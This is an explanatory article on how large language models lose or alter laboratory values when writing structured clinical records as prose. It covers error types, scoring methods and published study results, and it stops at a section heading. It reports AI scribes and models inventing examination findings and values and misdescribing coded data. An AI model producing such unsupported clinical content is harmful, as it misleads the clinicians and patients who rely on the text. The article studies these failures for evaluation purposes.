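# How faithfully large language models put structured clinical records into prose: lost and altered laboratory values

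## What does it mean to put a patient's table of results into prose?

Hospitals keep laboratory results as structured records, in rows with fields for the test name, value, unit and time. Hospitals and researchers now use large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to produce new text, to turn these records into readable prose. The prose may go to a doctor, the patient or another computer model. In writing it, the model can omit a laboratory value, drop a decimal, attach the value to the wrong test or day, or replace it with a word such as "elevated". Much of the evidence on how often this happens comes from experiments in which a model rewrote clinical notes, which were already prose, rather than tables.

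### An example record

The record below is an invented example and belongs to no real patient. Later sections return to it.

| Test | Result | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 1.2 mg/dL on day 1, 1.6 mg/dL on day 2 | A waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood |
| Potassium | 5.9 mmol/L | A mineral that the heart and nerves need within narrow limits |
| Haemoglobin | 7.4 g/dL | The protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells |
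| HbA1c | 6.5% | The share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, a guide to blood sugar over the past two or three months |
| High-sensitivity troponin | below 6 ng/L | A heart-muscle protein that leaks into the blood when the heart suffers damage |

The troponin entry gives a bound instead of an exact value because every laboratory method has a limit of quantification, the lowest concentration it can measure with acceptable precision. *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* defines this as the point where the coefficient of variation (the spread of repeated measurements divided by their mean) is 20% or less. For high-sensitivity troponin T the limit is 6 ng/L, and according to *Cardiac Troponin T Elevation Predicts Mortality in Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients*, "<6 ng/L" is the lowest result that a US laboratory may report. The instrument can often detect slightly lower concentrations, down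 to about 5 ng/L.

So a text that turns "below 6" into "6" has changed the result. Changing it to "undetectable" is also an error, though a less obvious one, because a concentration between 5 and 6 is detectable. This difference affects what doctors do next. Under the American guidelines that *Clinical Biochemistry of Serum Troponin* cites, an undetectable first result can reasonably exclude damage to the heart muscle if the electrocardiogram is normal and the symptoms began at least three hours before the patient arrived, whereas a detectable one calls for repeat tests.

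### What a laboratory result consists of

The number 5.9 means something only with a test name, a unit and a time beside it. Most results also come with a reference range (the values the laboratory regards as normal) and, if they fall outside it, a flag marking them as abnormal. US federal rules, published in the eCFR, require a laboratory's report to state the test, the result and, where applicable, the unit or an interpretation or both. The report need not include the reference range, but the laboratory must make it available to whoever ordered the test.

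A sentence that gives only "the sodium" could refer to any of several tests. LOINC, a coding system for laboratory tests and other observations, gives a separate code to each test with a clinically different meaning. It distinguishes tests by the substance, the property measured, the time span, the specimen, the type of scale and, where it affects interpretation, the method. A short list of LOINC examples includes three sodium tests: the concentration in serum or plasma, the concentration in urine, and the amount excreted in urine over 24 hours.

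The property also determines the unit. LOINC's *2160-0 Creatinine [Mass/volume] in Serum or Plasma* classes creatinine as a mass concentration, so its unit is milligrams per decilitre. Potassium's LOINC entry classes it as a substance concentration, which measures the number of particles, so its unit is millimoles per litre. Potassium has an atomic weight of 39.1, so 5.9 mmol/L is about 23 mg/dL. If a model writes "5.9 mg/dL", it copies every digit correctly but gives about a quarter of the true amount.

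Hospital systems often exchange results in FHIR, a standard from the organisation HL7. HL7's *Resource Observation* lists the fields for a single result in Release 4, which Release 5 has since replaced. The only compulsory top-level fields are the code for the test and a status such as preliminary, final or amended. The value is optional, and if it is missing, another field can give the reason. The reference range can name the age group or population it applies to. Its limits are inclusive, so if the range for potassium is 3.5 to 5.0, a result of 5.0 is normal.

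HL7's *Datatypes* splits the value further, into one field for the number, another for the unit, and a third, the comparator, for a sign such as "<". For the troponin in the example record, the number field holds only 6, so a program that copies the number and overlooks the comparator reports the result as 6 instead of <6. The standard also treats 0.010 and 0.01 as different because their precision differs, and systems must preserve that difference when they display a value. UCLH's *Alchemist for HIC Hearing Health*, from a London hospital group, documents a format that stores "<" as the code number 4171756, which software has to translate back before anyone can read it.

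The *labevents* table in MIMIC, a research database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, is a practical example. It has sixteen columns. Each row identifies the test by an item number, and the test's name is in a second table, *d_labitems*. The result is stored as text and, if it is numeric, also as a number, but in some rows it is in the free-text comments. Each row has one time that is usually when staff took the sample and another for when the result became available. These can be far apart, and a sample taken late on day 1 may well have a result on day 2.

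Before a language model receives anything, a program has to join the tables, pick a value column and a time, and decide whether to use the comments. Some errors that look like the language model's may come from these choices.

### Template, paraphrase and summary

Serialization is researchers' term for any conversion of a structured record into a string of text. The simplest kind uses a template, which produces the text by fixed rules, without a language model. For the example record, a template might produce one sentence per row, such as "The potassium is 5.9 mmol/L. The haemoglobin is 7.4 g/dL."

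A paraphrase is prose that a language model writes from the record, meant to keep the record's content. One might read, "Creatinine rose from 1.2 mg/dL on day 1 to 1.6 mg/dL on day 2. Potassium was 5.9 mmol/L, haemoglobin 7.4 g/dL and HbA1c 6.5%, and high-sensitivity troponin was below 6 ng/L." This paraphrase includes all six values from the record. The word "rose" isn't in the record, but it follows from the two creatinine values.

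A summary is meant to leave something out. "Kidney function has worsened since yesterday, with creatinine now 1.6 mg/dL and potassium 5.9 mmol/L" would be a reasonable summary for the night-shift doctor, who has to deal with the potassium before morning and has no use for an HbA1c. A diabetes clinic would want the HbA1c first. Whether a summary should drop a value depends on who reads it and why, so two competent doctors can disagree. There is much less room for disagreement about omissions from a paraphrase, because a reader who believes the text is complete will assume that a missing troponin was never ordered.

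Faithfulness is the agreement of the text with its source record, whether or not the record itself is right. Suppose that the potassium of 5.9 is an artefact, because red cells burst in the sample tube and released their potassium. A text that gives 5.9 is faithful and misleading. A text that gives 4.6, which may be closer to the patient's true level, is unfaithful. The definition may seem perverse, but it makes checking possible: anyone with the record and the text can compare them, and no one needs to know the truth about the patient. Both a paraphrase and a summary have to get right whatever values they give. Only the paraphrase also has to give them all. (The kinds of error, and the ways of counting them, come in the next section.)

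Here, the source record is the data the model received, which may already be incomplete. One can match 59.3 million results in MIMIC to a hospital stay by patient and time, but about 1.2 million of these have no stay number. Software that selects results by stay number will miss them, so the model's text can be faithful to its input and still lack results that the hospital has on file.

Templates can also lose information, even though no model is involved. Villalobos Carballo, Na and colleagues built a system that turns each column of a hospital's tables into a sentence and joins the sentences into one paragraph per patient per day. In *TabText* (2022) they compared several wordings by how well prediction models performed on the resulting text. The wording they chose omits missing values and replaces numbers with words, so the original values can't be recovered from it. Hegselmann, von Arnim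 and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, used a plainer template, a list with one medical code per line, and rounded values to two decimals. Their printed example gives a haematocrit of 24% but lists glucose, creatinine and sodium without values. They also kept only the latest entry for each code. In the example record, that rule would keep the creatinine of 1.6 but drop the earlier 1.2, so the text would no longer show the rise. A programmer can, however, predict what a template will lose by reading its rules, which apply the same way every time.

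### What the prose is for

Clinicians are the most obvious readers. *Clinical Insights*, a review of language models in medicine by Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2024), lists MEDSUM-ENT, which summarises conversations between patients and their doctors rather than tables. Patients are another audience, and the review includes summaries for laypersons among the applications that researchers have published on. For the example record, such a summary might explain that the potassium is too high and what that means. Its writer would have to decide whether "5.9 mmol/L" helps the patient or makes the explanation harder to follow.

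Some of the prose is used only as input to models that estimate, say, a patient's risk of dying or of needing intensive care. Many language models can make such predictions only if they receive the record as text. Healthcare Innovation's *UCLA’s AI Researchers Turn Fragmented EHR Data into ‘Pseudo-notes’* (2025) describes one such system, MEME. It sorts an emergency patient's data into blocks such as medications and vital signs, writes out each block with simple templates, and uses a language model to encode each block separately. TabLLM and Record2Vec, which come up later, also feed text from records to prediction models. The encoding usually produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. A value left out of the text can affect the embedding only indirectly, through whatever else the text contains.

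Developers also train language models on synthetic or rewritten medical text. For Clinical Camel, a 2023 medical model, developers converted clinical articles into artificial dialogues, as Neveditsin and colleagues report. Others have rewritten clinical notes. An altered value in such text becomes part of the next model's training data, though it does not directly harm any particular patient.

How much the text must include differs considerably between these uses. A patient may need only two numbers. A developer who wants text for training or for a prediction model often needs every result, but may not notice a missing one because nobody reads the output one patient at a time.

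### Tokens, context windows and output limits

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often word fragments or a few digits. "Haemoglobin" may take several, and "7.4" may become "7", "." and "4", depending on the model. Most models of this kind write one token at a time. Neveditsin and colleagues give the underlying formula, here for a text of n words:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

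A language model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. When it paraphrases a record, it therefore generates each value as a series of likely tokens, whereas a template copies the value from its field.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once. Its size varies greatly between models, and long hospital records can exceed it. Hegselmann and colleagues used the records of 6,739 patients, which contained more than 41.6 million clinical events (diagnoses, drugs, measurements and so on), or roughly 6,200 per patient. They allowed 8,192 tokens per record, which is little more than one token per event for an average patient. A single line such as "Systolic blood pressure (mmHg): 148" needs perhaps ten, so they kept only the latest entry for each code.

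The output limit is the most text a model may write, and either the system or the instruction can set it. It can force a model to omit results even when the whole record fits into the context window. If each result takes about ten tokens to state, a limit of 1,000 tokens leaves room for about 100 results, so a model given 500 has to leave most of them out. It will produce a summary even if the instruction asked for a complete account.

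One way around both limits is to cut a long record into chunks, short pieces that the model processes separately. Hegselmann and colleagues did this with older medical language models, feeding them 512 tokens at a time. But if the cut falls between day 1 and day 2 of the example record, one chunk holds a creatinine of 1.2 and the other a creatinine of 1.6, so the model never has both values in its input at once.

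## In what ways can a value be lost or changed, and how is that counted?

A paraphrase of the example record can go wrong in at least ten ways. The faulty texts in this table are invented.

| Kind of error | Example record | Faulty text |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | HbA1c 6.5% | No mention of HbA1c |
| Number replaced by a word | Potassium 5.9 mmol/L | "Potassium is elevated" |
| Rounding | Haemoglobin 7.4 g/dL | "Haemoglobin is about 7 g/dL" |
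| Changed digits | Potassium 5.9 mmol/L | "Potassium is 9.5 mmol/L" |
| Changed or missing unit | Creatinine 1.6 mg/dL | "Creatinine is 1.6 mmol/L" |
| Value attached to the wrong test | HbA1c 6.5%, haemoglobin 7.4 g/dL | "Haemoglobin is 6.5" |
| Wrong time or reversed trend | Creatinine 1.2, then 1.6 mg/dL | "Creatinine fell from 1.6 to 1.2 mg/dL" |
| Lost "below" or "above" sign | Troponin below 6 ng/L | "Troponin is 6 ng/L" |
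| Category code decoded wrongly | Troponin 6 ng/L, with a code that stands for "below" | "Troponin is above 6 ng/L" |
| Unmeasured value filled in | No sodium result | "Sodium is 140 mmol/L" |

Some of these errors are much easier to spot than others. A doctor would probably question a creatinine of 1.6 mmol/L, which is about eleven times the true amount, but a haemoglobin of 6.5 is believable for an anaemic patient.

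### Documented cases

Several documented cases come from AI scribes, programs that draft the clinical note from a consultation. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes and searched the 565 resulting notes for errors. In one consultation, the transcript gives a recalled HbA1c of about 7.7%, but the scribe's note records 7.0%. This scribe worked from audio, not a table, so speech recognition may have changed the digit before the program wrote any prose. Fox and colleagues list 21 findings of distorted diabetes results, but these come from only four consultations, and their method can count one error more than once.

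Another scribe note halves a dose. The clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note reads "500mg up to four times daily". The number and unit are correct, but the note leaves out the number of tablets.

Language models sometimes attach values to the wrong test when they rewrite hospital notes. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had small language models rewrite prose notes from MIMIC. One rewritten note gives a patient's blood pressure as 18/97 mmHg. In the original, 18 was the respiratory rate and 96 was the oxygen saturation, so the model attached two values to the wrong test and changed one of them. Another note gives a respiration rate of 142 per minute, but 142 was a blood pressure. Liu and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the shorthand in clinical notes,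 a cause that a table with a label on every field removes.

They also found true values attached to the wrong time. One text describes a pulse of 95 as the patient's most recent, although the original record has a later one, and another presents an emergency-room blood pressure as the pressure at discharge. Liu and colleagues class the first as a temporal error and the second as a misinterpretation, so the counts for each kind of error depend partly on how researchers sort them. In the scribe notes, Fox and colleagues found relative times changed to exact dates. For example, a patient's "yesterday" became August 9, 2026, the day before the researchers ran the consultation.

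Models can alter a value by rounding it. In *Redefining Health Care Data Interoperability*, Yoon, Han and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT structured measurements from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and it rounded a body mass index of 24.4383 to 24.44. Few readers would object to that, but rounding a haemoglobin of 7.4 to 7 would lose far more.

Wrongly decoded categories are a particular risk with tables, which often store categories as numbers. Maliha and Kabir (2026), in *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data*, had a model write short reports from 1,190 heart records. Their example report describes a woman's chest pain as "type 4, indicative of typical angina" (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart). In the official code list, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988), 1 means typical angina and 4 means asymptomatic. *CardioTabNet*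 (2025), which uses a combined dataset of the same size and kind, lists the same codes. The report therefore gives the patient the classic symptom of heart disease, although her record has the code for no symptoms. The prompt had told the model to include all variables exactly as given and to add no medical assumptions. Yoon and colleagues avoided this risk for sex by stating in the prompt that 0 meant female and 1 meant male.

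The same report describes the woman's fasting blood sugar as "within normal limits", but that field in UCI's list shows only whether the sugar is above 120 mg/dL. A patient with 118 mg/dL, which is above normal, would have the same code as one with 85 mg/dL. The model changed "not above 120" to "normal", which is a stronger claim than the data support.

Filled-in values can look just like measured ones. Fox and colleagues found notes of telephone consultations that included physical-examination findings, although nobody had examined the patient. In another note, a temperature the patient had taken at home appears as 13.7°C among the clinician's measurements.

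### Value recall and value precision

Two fractions cover most of these errors:

Value recall = record values that the text gives correctly ÷ all values in the record

Value precision = values in the text that match the record ÷ all values in the text

An omission lowers only recall, and an invented value lowers only precision. An altered value lowers both, because the text lacks the right value and contains a wrong one. "Potassium is elevated" counts as an omission because it contains no number to compare. A text containing only such sentences has zero recall and undefined precision. A text that gives one correct value and nothing else has 100% precision, so neither figure means much without the other.

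One paraphrase of the six values in the example record reads, "Haemoglobin is about 7 g/dL, potassium 5.9 mmol/L, creatinine 1.6 mg/dL and troponin 6 ng/L."

| Record | Text | Exact match | Number within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, day 1: 1.2 mg/dL | Not given | No | No |
| Creatinine, day 2: 1.6 mg/dL | 1.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Potassium: 5.9 mmol/L | 5.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Haemoglobin: 7.4 g/dL | About 7 | No | Yes |
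| HbA1c: 6.5% | Not given | No | No |
| Troponin: below 6 ng/L | 6 | No | Yes |

With exact matching, recall is 2/6 and precision is 2/4. This counts the creatinine of 1.6 as correct even though the text doesn't date it. A scorer who also required the day would reject that value, and recall would fall to 1/6 and precision to 1/4.

With a tolerance of 0.5, recall rises to 4/6 and precision to 4/4, though the text is the same. The haemoglobin now counts as a match because it is only 0.4 off, and the troponin does because the comparison covers only the number, not the "below".

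### Why one tolerance cannot suit every test

Maliha and Kabir used such a tolerance, counting a number as correct if it differed from the original by less than 0.5, to allow for minor rounding. For whole numbers such as age, this amounts to exact matching. But their data also include ST depression, a shift in the electrocardiogram trace that is usually no more than a few millimetres, so a difference of nearly 0.5 is large.

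Laboratory values vary even more in scale. A tolerance of 0.5 is negligible for a platelet count of 255. But it exceeds the rise in creatinine in the example record, from 1.2 to 1.6 mg/dL, so a text that gave 1.2 for both days would pass. If the laboratory had reported creatinine in µmol/L, as many do, the second value would be about 141, and a tolerance of 0.5 would be very strict.

The rule can be loose. In the UK Biobank sample that Yoon and colleagues used, HDL cholesterol averaged 1.46, with a standard deviation of 0.38. If the values follow a bell curve, a text that gave every person the average would be within 0.5 of the true value for about four people in five.

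A percentage tolerance solves only part of the problem, because each test needs its own limit. A tolerance of 10% is tight enough to tell a creatinine of 1.2 from one of 1.6, but it would accept anything from 126 to 154 for a sodium of 140, a range that runs from seriously low to seriously high. Another option is to accept a number only if it is the original correctly rounded to the decimals shown, and to count rounded values separately. Under that rule, "7" is a correct rounding of 7.4, but "7.0" is an error for an HbA1c of 7.7.

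Yoon and colleagues counted every changed value and also calculated the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the original and final numbers. The error depends heavily on the scale of each test. Among about 12,000 values, a platelet count that is off by 100 adds roughly 0.8 to it, while an HbA1c that is off by 0.7 adds about 0.00004. Missing values add nothing because there is no second number to compare.

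### Splitting a text into single claims

Calculating recall and precision for values requires a list of the values in both the source and the generated text. When the source is prose, or when researchers also want to check diagnoses and treatments, they can split each text into atomic facts, which are claims too simple to divide further. A model then judges whether the other text supports each claim.

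Liu and colleagues define precision as the share of claims in the rewritten note that the original note supports:

Precision = (1 / |C_S|) × Σ [N_H ⊨ c], summed over every claim c in C_S

C_S is the set of claims from the rewritten (synthetic) note, |C_S| is their number, and N_H is the original, human-written note. The bracket equals 1 if the note supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Recall runs in the other direction, from the claims in the original, C_H, to those in the rewritten note:

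Recall = (1 / |C_H|) × Σ [C_S ⊨ c], summed over every claim c in C_H

To score precision, the judge is given the whole original note. To score recall, it is given only the claims that another model extracted from the rewritten note, so a fact that the extracting model missed counts as lost even if the rewritten note contains it. Liu and colleagues used one version of Google's Gemini to split the notes into claims and another to judge the claims. Some pairs of notes needed more than 500 model calls, and the team checked only 25 notes this way.

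The score for a laboratory value depends heavily on how the model splits the text into claims. Liu and colleagues' prompt includes a model answer that splits one sentence about a dense consolidation in the left lower lobe of the lung into five claims. A model that splits text this finely might turn "Potassium is 9.5 mmol/L" into "The patient had a potassium test" and "The result was 9.5 mmol/L". If only the first claim is true, the sentence scores 1/2, whereas value precision would give it zero.

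The judge must also decide what counts as support, such as whether 7.4 entails "about 7", or whether 5.9 entails "elevated" when the source has no reference range. The prompt requires the source to fully entail the claim but sets no numerical tolerance. Two judges could therefore answer differently, as could the same judge on different days. A program that compares numbers at least applies the same rule every time.

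### The round-trip test

A program can compare two tables more easily than it can compare a table with a paragraph, so the round-trip test turns the paragraph back into a table. *Data Overdose?* (2025), a paper on extracting facts from text, describes round-trip validation as a common check in file conversion and translation, where data is converted into another format and back to see whether the result matches the original.

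For a clinical record, the test has four steps:

1. A language model receives the record and writes a paraphrase.
2. A second prompt, to the same model or another one, supplies the paraphrase without the record, together with a list of fields to fill in.
3. The model extracts a value for each field.
4. A program compares the extracted values with the originals.

Yoon and colleagues used ChatGPT 3.5 for both the writing and the extraction. In their first prompt, they told it to "summarize" the patient's condition but also to include all the information and keep laboratory values as numbers, so in practice they were asking for a paraphrase.

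Maliha and Kabir added a step before extraction, in which a model compared each report with the record and corrected any missing or contradictory values. Their score therefore doesn't show how often the first drafts were wrong. It is the percentage of the 11 fields that match, so a single mismatch lowers it to 90.9%, and a patient's report that scores above 90% has at most one mismatch.

The weak point of the test is that the extracting model can also make errors. If the paraphrase correctly gives "below 6 ng/L" and the model extracts 6, the test counts the error against the writing model. Yoon and colleagues compared only the first table with the last, so their results cannot show which step lost a value. If the writing model preserves 99% of values, the extracting model reads 99% correctly, and their errors are independent, the test will show about 98% of values preserved. That implies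 an error rate about twice the writing model's actual rate.

Errors can also cancel out, which is worse for anyone relying on the score. For example, if an extractor picks up the "4" in the chest pain description "type 4, indicative of typical angina", it returns the original code, and the report is scored as correct even though the sentence misinforms its reader. Even if the text left out the "4", a model that wrongly links code 4 to typical angina could convert "typical angina" back to 4. Unit errors can be missed in the same way. If the paraphrase gives potassium as 5.9 mg/dL and the form asks only for a number, the extractor returns 5.9, and the program finds a match.

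The list of fields also limits what the test can find. An invented sodium value goes unnoticed if the form has no field for sodium. Yoon and colleagues looked for values that appeared in the final table but not in the original, which catches invented values only for the listed laboratory tests.

Researchers can measure the extractor's accuracy separately by giving it template sentences whose values they already know. This may overstate its accuracy, because template sentences are easier to read than free prose. Researchers can also have people read a sample of the paraphrases.

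### Why similarity scores barely register a wrong digit

*Data Overdose?* uses a variant of the round-trip test in which a model rebuilds a sentence from the extracted facts and a program measures how similar it is to the original. Many studies of text generation rely on similarity scores, which work poorly for numbers.

ROUGE counts the words or word sequences that two texts share. The complete paraphrase of the example record in the previous section has 31 words, counting each number and each unit as one. Changing the potassium from 5.9 to 9.5 leaves 30 of them unchanged, so the simplest version of ROUGE gives about 97%. Swapping the potassium and haemoglobin numbers gives 100%, because all 31 words are still in the text and this version ignores word order. Some software splits numbers at the decimal point and would also miss the change from 5.9 to 9.5, because both numbers contain a 5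 and a 9.

BERTScore is meant to compare meanings. It gives each token an embedding that depends on the surrounding words, matches each token with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested it on financial sentences. "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" and the same sentence with 20% scored 0.97. A 4% rise scored as more similar to a 40% rise (0.976) than to a 3.56% rise (0.964).

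Huang and colleagues offer two reasons. The tokenizer breaks 3.56 into "3", "." and "56", so no single token represents the size of the number, and "4" closely matches "40" because the two look alike. A version of the model with extra training on financial text did no better. The researchers expect the same problem in medical records, although they didn't test any.

BERTScore can detect some differences between numbers. When Huang and colleagues made several variants of one sentence, it rated the nearest number as more similar than the farthest in 83% to 92% of cases, depending on how they had changed the numbers. When they compared pairs drawn from different sentences, it put about 67% in the right order after random changes to the numbers, but only about 48%, no better than chance, after rule-based changes such as an extra decimal. The correct order in that comparison depended on the absolute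 difference between the numbers, so the test itself may explain part of the failure. However, a wrong number changes the score very little, and harmless changes of wording can change it more. In *DEMETR* (2022), a study of scores for machine translation, BERTScore's sensitivity to a wrong number was 0.044, compared with 0.33 for converting the sentence to lower case. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) also found altered numbers and dates that BERTScore did not penalise.

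*Beyond Fluency* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical text, with a different kind of error. In reports of spine scans, superficial changes of structure lowered the BERTScore by 11.5%, while swapping anatomical locations lowered it by 5.3%. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that a paraphrase has kept its laboratory values.

### Which values should a summary contain?

For a paraphrase, the denominator of recall is every value in the record. For a summary, someone has to decide which omissions count.

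The night-shift summary from the previous section gives two of the six values, a creatinine of 1.6 and a potassium of 5.9, so its recall against all six is 2/6. If the night doctor needs only those two, recall is 2/2. Another doctor might also want the earlier creatinine, to see the size of the rise, and the haemoglobin, because 7.4 is low. Recall is then 2/4. Precision is 2/2 in every case. In a fair test, the evaluators list the required values before anyone reads the summary, since a list drawn up afterwards is likely to follow what the summary includes.

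*CliniCIRCA* (2026), which had a model summarise mental-health notes, shows how far the two measures can diverge. A judge checked the claims in 52 summaries and found five distorted claims in total. A separate program compared the medical concepts in each summary with those in its source and found a recall of 0.519, meaning that about half the source concepts were missing. The judge could not detect these omissions because it checked only claims that the summaries made. But the low recall doesn't prove that the summaries were bad, since the denominator included concepts that a good summary might drop. Concept matching also didn't check whether the summaries placed events at the right time.

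Fox and colleagues had the same difficulty with scribe notes. Two AI models reviewed the suspected errors, with instructions to reject any they defensibly could, and a third model settled disagreements. The models upheld 32.2% of suspected errors in doses and measured values, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. The researchers had a model examine 40 of the rejected omissions, and it classed 42.5% as immaterial and another 22.5% as unnecessary in that kind of note. In 25%, the fact was elsewhere in the note. Checking an omission requires a judgement about what belongs in the text, as well as the comparison with the source that is enough to check a wrong number.

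Counts per sentence or per note raise the same issue. Fox and colleagues report that doctors who annotated AI-written notes for *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) found a hallucination in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, while 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts contained something the notes had left out. These percentages can't simply be added, because they have different denominators. They also can't be compared directly with the 31.3% of whole notes in which Fox and colleagues found at least one error, because a long note has many more chances to contain an error than a single sentence does.

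### Is a clinical inference a hallucination?

Researchers use "hallucination" for model output that the source doesn't support, but they disagree about how direct the support must be. In the example record, "creatinine rose" follows by arithmetic, while "potassium is high" requires a reference range. "The patient has acute kidney injury" is a conclusion a doctor might well draw, but the record contains no diagnosis.

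Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Literal Summarization* that strict checking counts acceptable clinical wording and inference as errors. The team, at the documentation company Augnito, had a language model write notes from 100 consultations and used two automated judges to check the notes. The strict judge flagged any claim not explicitly in the transcript, which gave an average hallucination rate of 35.2%. The other accepted synonyms, standard phrases and reasonable medical inferences, which gave a rate of 9.1%. Human annotators put the rate at 10.4%.

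They base their argument on the purpose of a clinical note. If a patient describes burning stomach pain after months of daily ibuprofen, a doctor expects the assessment to mention a suspected ulcer, even if nobody used the word in the conversation. Penalising such inferences may train a model to leave them out. The strict judge also flagged some things that were plainly not errors, such as "lisinopril" where the patient had used the brand name Zestril.

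Still, the similar averages of 9.1% and 10.4% do not show that the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims. The second judge also had a medical knowledge base and instructions to search the whole note for support, so the fall from 35.2% cannot be attributed to inference alone.

The sample note that Vachhani and colleagues print shows the risk of judging tolerantly. The patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years, and the note has "15 pack-year history". A pack-year is one pack of cigarettes a day for a year, so the note implies that he smoked about a pack a day, though he never said how much he smoked. The note also gives his age as 54, which is not in the transcript. The tolerant judge accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the printed transcript has no vital signs.

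Fox and colleagues take neither side, arguing that an error rate is meaningful only alongside the standard that produced it. They tested this by giving the same model the same 1,295 suspected errors under two instructions. The model upheld 9.3% when told to reject whatever it defensibly could, and 79.0% when told to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. Human review doesn't settle which standard is right either. In a single session, a physician author of the study upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors that the strict panel had confirmed, but also judged all nine sampled errors that the panel had rejected to be genuine.

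When the source is a structured record, scoring values and interpretations separately can keep much of this dispute from affecting the count of value errors. For example, "Acute kidney injury, creatinine 1.6 mg/dL" contains one value, which matches the record, and one diagnosis, which a clinician has to judge. If the text gives a creatinine of 1.9 instead, the value is wrong even if the clinical reasoning is sound.

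## How often do values go missing or change?

On records with about a dozen values, even an old language model kept more than 99% of them. Small models that rewrote long hospital notes lost roughly 30% to 70% of the facts. Apparently no one has published measurements for the case that probably matters most to hospitals, in which a current leading model writes out a table of several hundred laboratory results.

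### A thousand short records

The best result comes from the 2024 round-trip test by Yoon and colleagues at Yonsei University in South Korea. They drew 1,000 UK Biobank participants at random and gave ChatGPT 3.5 up to 13 items for each person: age, sex, body mass index and ten laboratory tests. Some people lacked some tests, so the total was 11,996 values, about 12 per person. The researchers had tried out their prompts on other data, and they set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero.

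After the model had turned the values into prose and back into a table, 23 were missing and 24 had changed.

| Item | Values at the start | Missing at the end | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 994 | 0 | 24 |
| Creatinine | 920 | 13 | 0 |
| Triglycerides (a blood fat) | 919 | 10 | 0 |
| The other ten items together | 9,163 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11,996 | 23 | 24 |

All 24 changes came from rounding the body mass index. Value recall is 99.6%, or 99.8% if the rounded values count as correct. Creatinine was missing for 13 of 920 people (1.4%), about seven times the overall omission rate. The published averages imply that the missing creatinine values had a mean of about 79, compared with 73 for the whole group, so they seem to have been fairly ordinary results. It is unclear why only creatinine and triglycerides went missing, or whether the writing or the reading step lost them.

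The task was also easy. Each person had only one value per test, so the model didn't have to track dates or distinguish earlier results from later ones. ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, and a newer model would probably do at least as well on the same records. The study is useful mainly as a historical baseline for short, tidy input.

### From one value to a whole record

An error rate of 47 in 11,996 is about 0.4% per value. What that means for a whole record depends on how long the record is. If every value has the same chance p of going wrong, and each error is independent of the others, the chance that a record of n values comes through intact is:

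P(intact) = (1 − p)ⁿ

By this calculation, about 95% of records with 12 values would contain no errors, compared with about 31% of records with 300 values. A patient can easily accumulate 300 values during a long hospital stay, and a record of that length would contain 1.2 errors on average. If we ignore the rounding and count only missing values, just 56% of the 300-value records would be complete.

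The first figure is consistent with the data. Each person in the Yonsei sample had at most one body mass index, one creatinine and one triglyceride value, so the 47 errors affected between 24 and 47 people. That leaves 95.3% to 97.6% of the records intact.

The second figure is an extrapolation, and there is good reason to doubt it, because all the errors fell on three of the 13 items and the other ten had none in more than 9,000 values. If the risk depends on the test, it also depends on which tests a long record contains. A record with 14 daily creatinine values, each with a 1.4% chance of going missing, would have an 18% chance of missing at least one, while a record made up of liver enzymes might lose none.

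Errors may also cluster. If a model occasionally dropped a whole panel of ten results but made no other mistakes, the same average error rate would leave about 89% of 300-value records intact, but each damaged record would lack at least ten values. However, the error rate may rise with the length of the record, as the evidence from long notes below suggests, and 31% would then be too high.

### Checking the prose by hand

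A more direct method is to have people compare the prose with the table. Bateni and Abdolali (2026) did this in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, using the records of children who came to a hospital in Regensburg, Germany, with abdominal pain and possible appendicitis. A template first turned each child's table into sentences. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, then reworded them to sound more natural, with instructions to preserve every clinical detail and add nothing.

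The researchers randomly sampled 31 of the 202 texts in their test set and checked about 20 features in each. They found 21 errors in about 620 checks, or 3.4%. Ten were omissions and seven were contradictions. In three cases the model replaced a specific finding with a vaguer description, and in one it turned a missing value into a zero. In ten texts from a second hospital, in Düsseldorf, they found five errors in about 170 checks, or 2.9%.

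These rates are seven to nine times the Yonsei rate, but the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. The features in the German records include findings such as nausea and rebound tenderness as well as laboratory values, and the audit gives no separate rate for numbers. The sample is also small, with 21 errors in 620 checks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 5%. The audit's big advantage is that it didn't use a second model to extract the values, so none of the errors can come from that step.

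It also provides a small test of the independence assumption. With an error rate of 3.4% and 20 features per text, the formula gives about 50% of texts free of errors, and the actual figure was 14 of 31, or 45%. Another 13 texts had one error, four had two and none had more, which is roughly what we would expect if errors were independent. At the same rate, a text covering 300 values would contain about ten errors, and an error-free one would be extremely rare.

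Bateni and Abdolali print one rewritten text that is fluent but contains a serious error. A 12-year-old girl reports "7.7 white blood cells per microliter", a thousandth of the true count. Their system measures white cells in billions per litre, and 7.7 billion per litre is 7,700 per microlitre. The printed excerpt of the template skips the line on white cells, so either the template or the model may have introduced the wrong unit. The girl also reports that her CRP, a marker of inflammation, was zero. That may be a genuine result, but it is worth checking because the audit found a missing value written as zero elsewhere.

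### One mismatch in half of the reports
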